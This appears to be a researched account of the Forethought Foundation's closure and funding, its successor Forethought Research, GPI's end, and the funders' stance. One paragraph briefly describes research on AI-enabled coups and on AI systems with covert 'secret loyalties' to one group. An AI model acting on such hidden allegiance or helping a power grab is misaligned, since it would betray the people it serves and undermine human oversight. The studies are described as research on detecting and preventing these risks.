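The Forethought Foundation closed in 2024, at most twenty months after Open Philanthropy's grant. In *Nonprofits*, MacAskill says it ran from 2018 to 2024 but does not explain why it ended, and neither the foundation nor Effective Ventures seems to have published a reason. The fellowship and the summer course stopped, but a new team that studies superintelligent AI kept the name and took over some of its legal and administrative arrangements.

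### The change of direction

The shift began before the closure. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) reported that in the year to June 2024 Forethought worked mainly on longtermist ideas, particularly how to handle a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI, which it first explored and then made the project's central focus. It hired new staff, including an executive director, and drafted a research agenda. The trustees also mentioned new translations of *What We Owe the Future*, but did not mention fellows or courses.

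Forethought probably spent much of Open Philanthropy's grant that year, so some of the money meant for academic research on global priorities may have gone towards early work on AI strategy. That would not necessarily have broken the grant's terms, because superintelligent AI could matter enormously for the long-run future, but it is quite different from paying graduate students. Stipends for the 2023 fellows and the second summer course probably fell in the same year, and the accounts do not separate these costs from the AI work.

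A second grant of the same size looks unlikely, at least through the British charity. Forethought's income there was −£147,720 that year. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) later explained that it recorded charges for central services as reductions in its projects' income, which may account for part of the negative figure. But if Open Philanthropy had given another £278,488, those reductions would have had to total £426,208 to produce that figure, or 71% of what Forethought spent in Britain that year.

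Open Philanthropy was still funding the British charity, though it gave less than before. It gave £14,393,034 in the year to June 2024 and £7,076,993 in the year after. The trustees did not say how much of this, if any, was for Forethought.

Effective Ventures was separating from all its projects by then. In *EV updates*, it described the separation as a way to "decentralize the effective altruism ecosystem" and announced it together with a settlement with the bankruptcy estate of FTX. The separation does not explain why Forethought's programmes ended, since other projects continued much the same work after leaving. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI became independent in November 2024 and 80,000 Hours in March 2025.

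A shortage of money doesn't explain the change very well either, because Forethought had more than £1 million in its British fund in June 2023. It seems more likely that MacAskill and the others came to think AI was more important, and that having to set up a new organisation gave them a natural moment to change course, but this is a guess from the order of events.

### The end of the fellowship and of GPI

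The fellowship that Forethought had merged with the Global Priorities Institute's programme did not run in 2024. The institute planned the next one for 15 June to 10 July 2025. It gave both autumn or winter 2024 and autumn or winter 2025 as the time applications would open, though the second would have been too late. There is no sign that the 2025 fellowship took place.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, again without a published reason. Its last recorded support from Open Philanthropy was £2,395,000 in October 2023, 21 months earlier. Effective Ventures' British charity still held £268,159 for GPI a month before the closure, so that fund had not run out, but GPI also kept money elsewhere.

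In its closing statement, the Global Priorities Institute reported 20 academic workshops and listed 14 placements for alumni of its predoctoral programme in economics, including two at Chicago and two at the London School of Economics. It also called the summer fellowship successful but did not say how many fellows stayed in the field.

The institute's final list of publications includes *What We Owe the Future*, which the Forethought Foundation had supported and promoted, and working papers by Petra Kosonen and Karri Heikkinen, both former Forethought fellows. Counting the two organisations' outputs separately would therefore count some work twice.

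### The summer course moves to Stanford

Philip Trammell's summer course had a clearer successor. He moved to Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab as a postdoc and ran a free two-week course there in August 2025 on the economics of transformative AI. Trammell and Mazlish described it as largely an extension of the AI material from the Oxford courses of 2022 and 2023.

Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $165,000 to Stanford to help Trammell develop and organise the course. That is just under half of what it had given the Forethought Foundation, and about $3,400 for each student who came. The gift may not have covered the full cost, because when applications opened Trammell and Mazlish did not yet know how much money they would have for travel and accommodation.

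According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, 32 of the 48 students who attended were doing an economics PhD or about to start one. This was two-thirds of the class, compared with just under half in Oxford in 2022, so the course attracted more of its intended audience.

The course started with standard models of economic growth and how they change as machines take over more work. Much depends on bottlenecks. If AI could do half of a research project instantly, but people still had to do the other half at their usual speed, the project would take half as long, however good the AI became. Growth could be much faster if AI took over the remaining half too. Later lectures covered the financial effects of AI, inequality, safety and governance. The final lecture drew on MacAskill's 2025 work on how good the future could be.

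The lab reported that a significant majority of students would strongly recommend the course. Some wanted more time to share research ideas, a session on AI itself, and more discussion of how AI's current effects relate to models of a much more automated economy. The course did not run in summer 2026.

Open Philanthropy therefore kept supporting one former Forethought activity after the foundation dropped it. But the Stanford course was narrower than the Oxford one and covered only AI.

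### Two organisations called Forethought

The new organisation calls itself Forethought and uses the old foundation's web address, so the two are easy to confuse. "Forethought Research" is a clearer name for the new one.

| | Forethought Foundation | Forethought Research |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 2018 to 2024 | since mid-2024 |
| Main work | funding and training academics | research by its own staff |
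| Subject | global priorities research, mainly in philosophy and economics | strategy for the transition to superintelligent AI |
| MacAskill's role | founder and director | co-founder and senior research fellow |
| Yearly spending | up to about £1.96 million in Britain | $4.1 million planned for 2026 |

Forethought's *Donate* page lists more than 20 research papers from its first year. One of the best known is about AI-enabled coups. A small group trying to seize power normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, the group might need far fewer people. Forethought Research has followed this up with work on detecting "secret loyalties", where an AI system covertly serves one person or group.

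Forethought Research still works on some of the old foundation's questions. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss how donors could do the most good during and after a period of very rapid AI progress. MacAskill also wrote a 2026 paper on risk-averse AIs with Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had worked at GPI, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill*. The organization's audience has changed more than its questions, since it also advises staff at AI companies.

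Open Philanthropy's £278,488 grant went to the old foundation, so it would be a stretch to count anything Forethought Research achieves as a result of that grant. At most, the money may have helped keep the project going while its staff decided what to do next.

### What Coefficient Giving thought of the new organisation

On 21 November 2025, a few days after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Forethought asked for donations on the EA Forum. It wrote that Coefficient Giving had evaluated and endorsed the organisation, and that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy were both recommending it to donors in their networks.

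A reader asked why Good Ventures had not filled the gap. Forethought Research replied that, as it understood the situation, Coefficient Giving was still keen to recommend Forethought but had recently confirmed with Good Ventures that it was "not a good fit" for Good Ventures' preferences at the time. Forethought could not speak to Good Ventures' reasons. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher with a budget to give away through the funding site Manifund, was told something similar. Commenting on Forethought's appeal there, Nanda wrote that Open Philanthropy could not fund the organisation directly but still endorsed it. Nanda did not think the reasons were important.

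These positions are compatible because Coefficient Giving's staff give advice and the donor decides. The staff can judge that a grant would do a lot of good per dollar, but Good Ventures also has to find time to understand the work and be willing to support it publicly. Both may be much easier for another donor who already knows the field.

Good Ventures had made a similar argument in 2024, when it announced that it would leave a "handful of sub-causes". It estimated that these made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said it had expanded so quickly that its leaders had too much to manage, and it wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It described this as its own decision, made without Open Philanthropy's staff, and said it was not judging the value of the work.

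Good Ventures did not name the areas. A commenter under *An update from Good Ventures*, the forum post about the decision, listed the ones they knew of: wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own) and some gene editing. This list overlaps somewhat with the plans of Forethought Research, which hoped to work on digital rights. Good Ventures later became open to funding work on digital minds again, and to considering a few proposals case by case in macrostrategy, the study of very large questions about humanity's future. Forethought Research works on macrostrategy, so its subject alone might not have ruled out funding.

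There is no good evidence connecting the 2024 decision with the closure of the Forethought Foundation in the same year. Good Ventures had told the affected grantees before its announcement, and nobody has publicly identified the foundation as one of them. Forethought had also started moving towards AI during the previous financial year.

### Other donors

The 2024 decision made other donors more important to Open Philanthropy. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy explained that it had always planned to advise more donors once it was finding enough grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, and that it would now do so sooner. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called the start of the organisation's second decade a major change in direction. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation directed over $200 million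 from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the amount in 2024.

An endorsement from Coefficient Giving could therefore be valuable even without Good Ventures' money. Forethought Research raised $5.2 million from private donors and institutions in the 12 months before its Manifund appeal, but did not say how much came through either endorsement.

The endorsements are also less independent than they might look. Tom Davidson, a co-founder, had worked on Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which studied questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. Longview had been a project of the same British charity as Forethought until February 2024. The endorsers may therefore have understood the work unusually well, but they were also assessing people they knew.

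The quality of the research is also hard for an outsider to judge. Forethought Research called donating a "high variance bet" and said it was unclear how to estimate its cost-effectiveness even roughly. On Manifund, a commenter named Serhat criticised Forethought's paper on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. The answer depends heavily on how much software efficiency improves each time total research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, progress can accelerate, but if it less than doubles, progress slows. The paper's estimate for computer vision ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 doublings of efficiency, which allows either outcome. Serhat also argued that podcast views and influence among fellow researchers do not show that any risk has fallen.

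In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million to expand and operate until June 2027, or $2.4 million to keep to its basic budget. The basic budget for 2026 covered about 13 full-time staff, and the larger one covered 16. Without new donations, its existing funds would last until mid-December 2026 on the basic budget. Forethought was still publishing that October, but there seems to be no public account of how much it raised.

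As of December 2026, there also seems to be no public record of a grant from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures to Forethought Research. Donors who followed Coefficient Giving's recommendation may have given privately, so it is unclear how much money the recommendation brought in.
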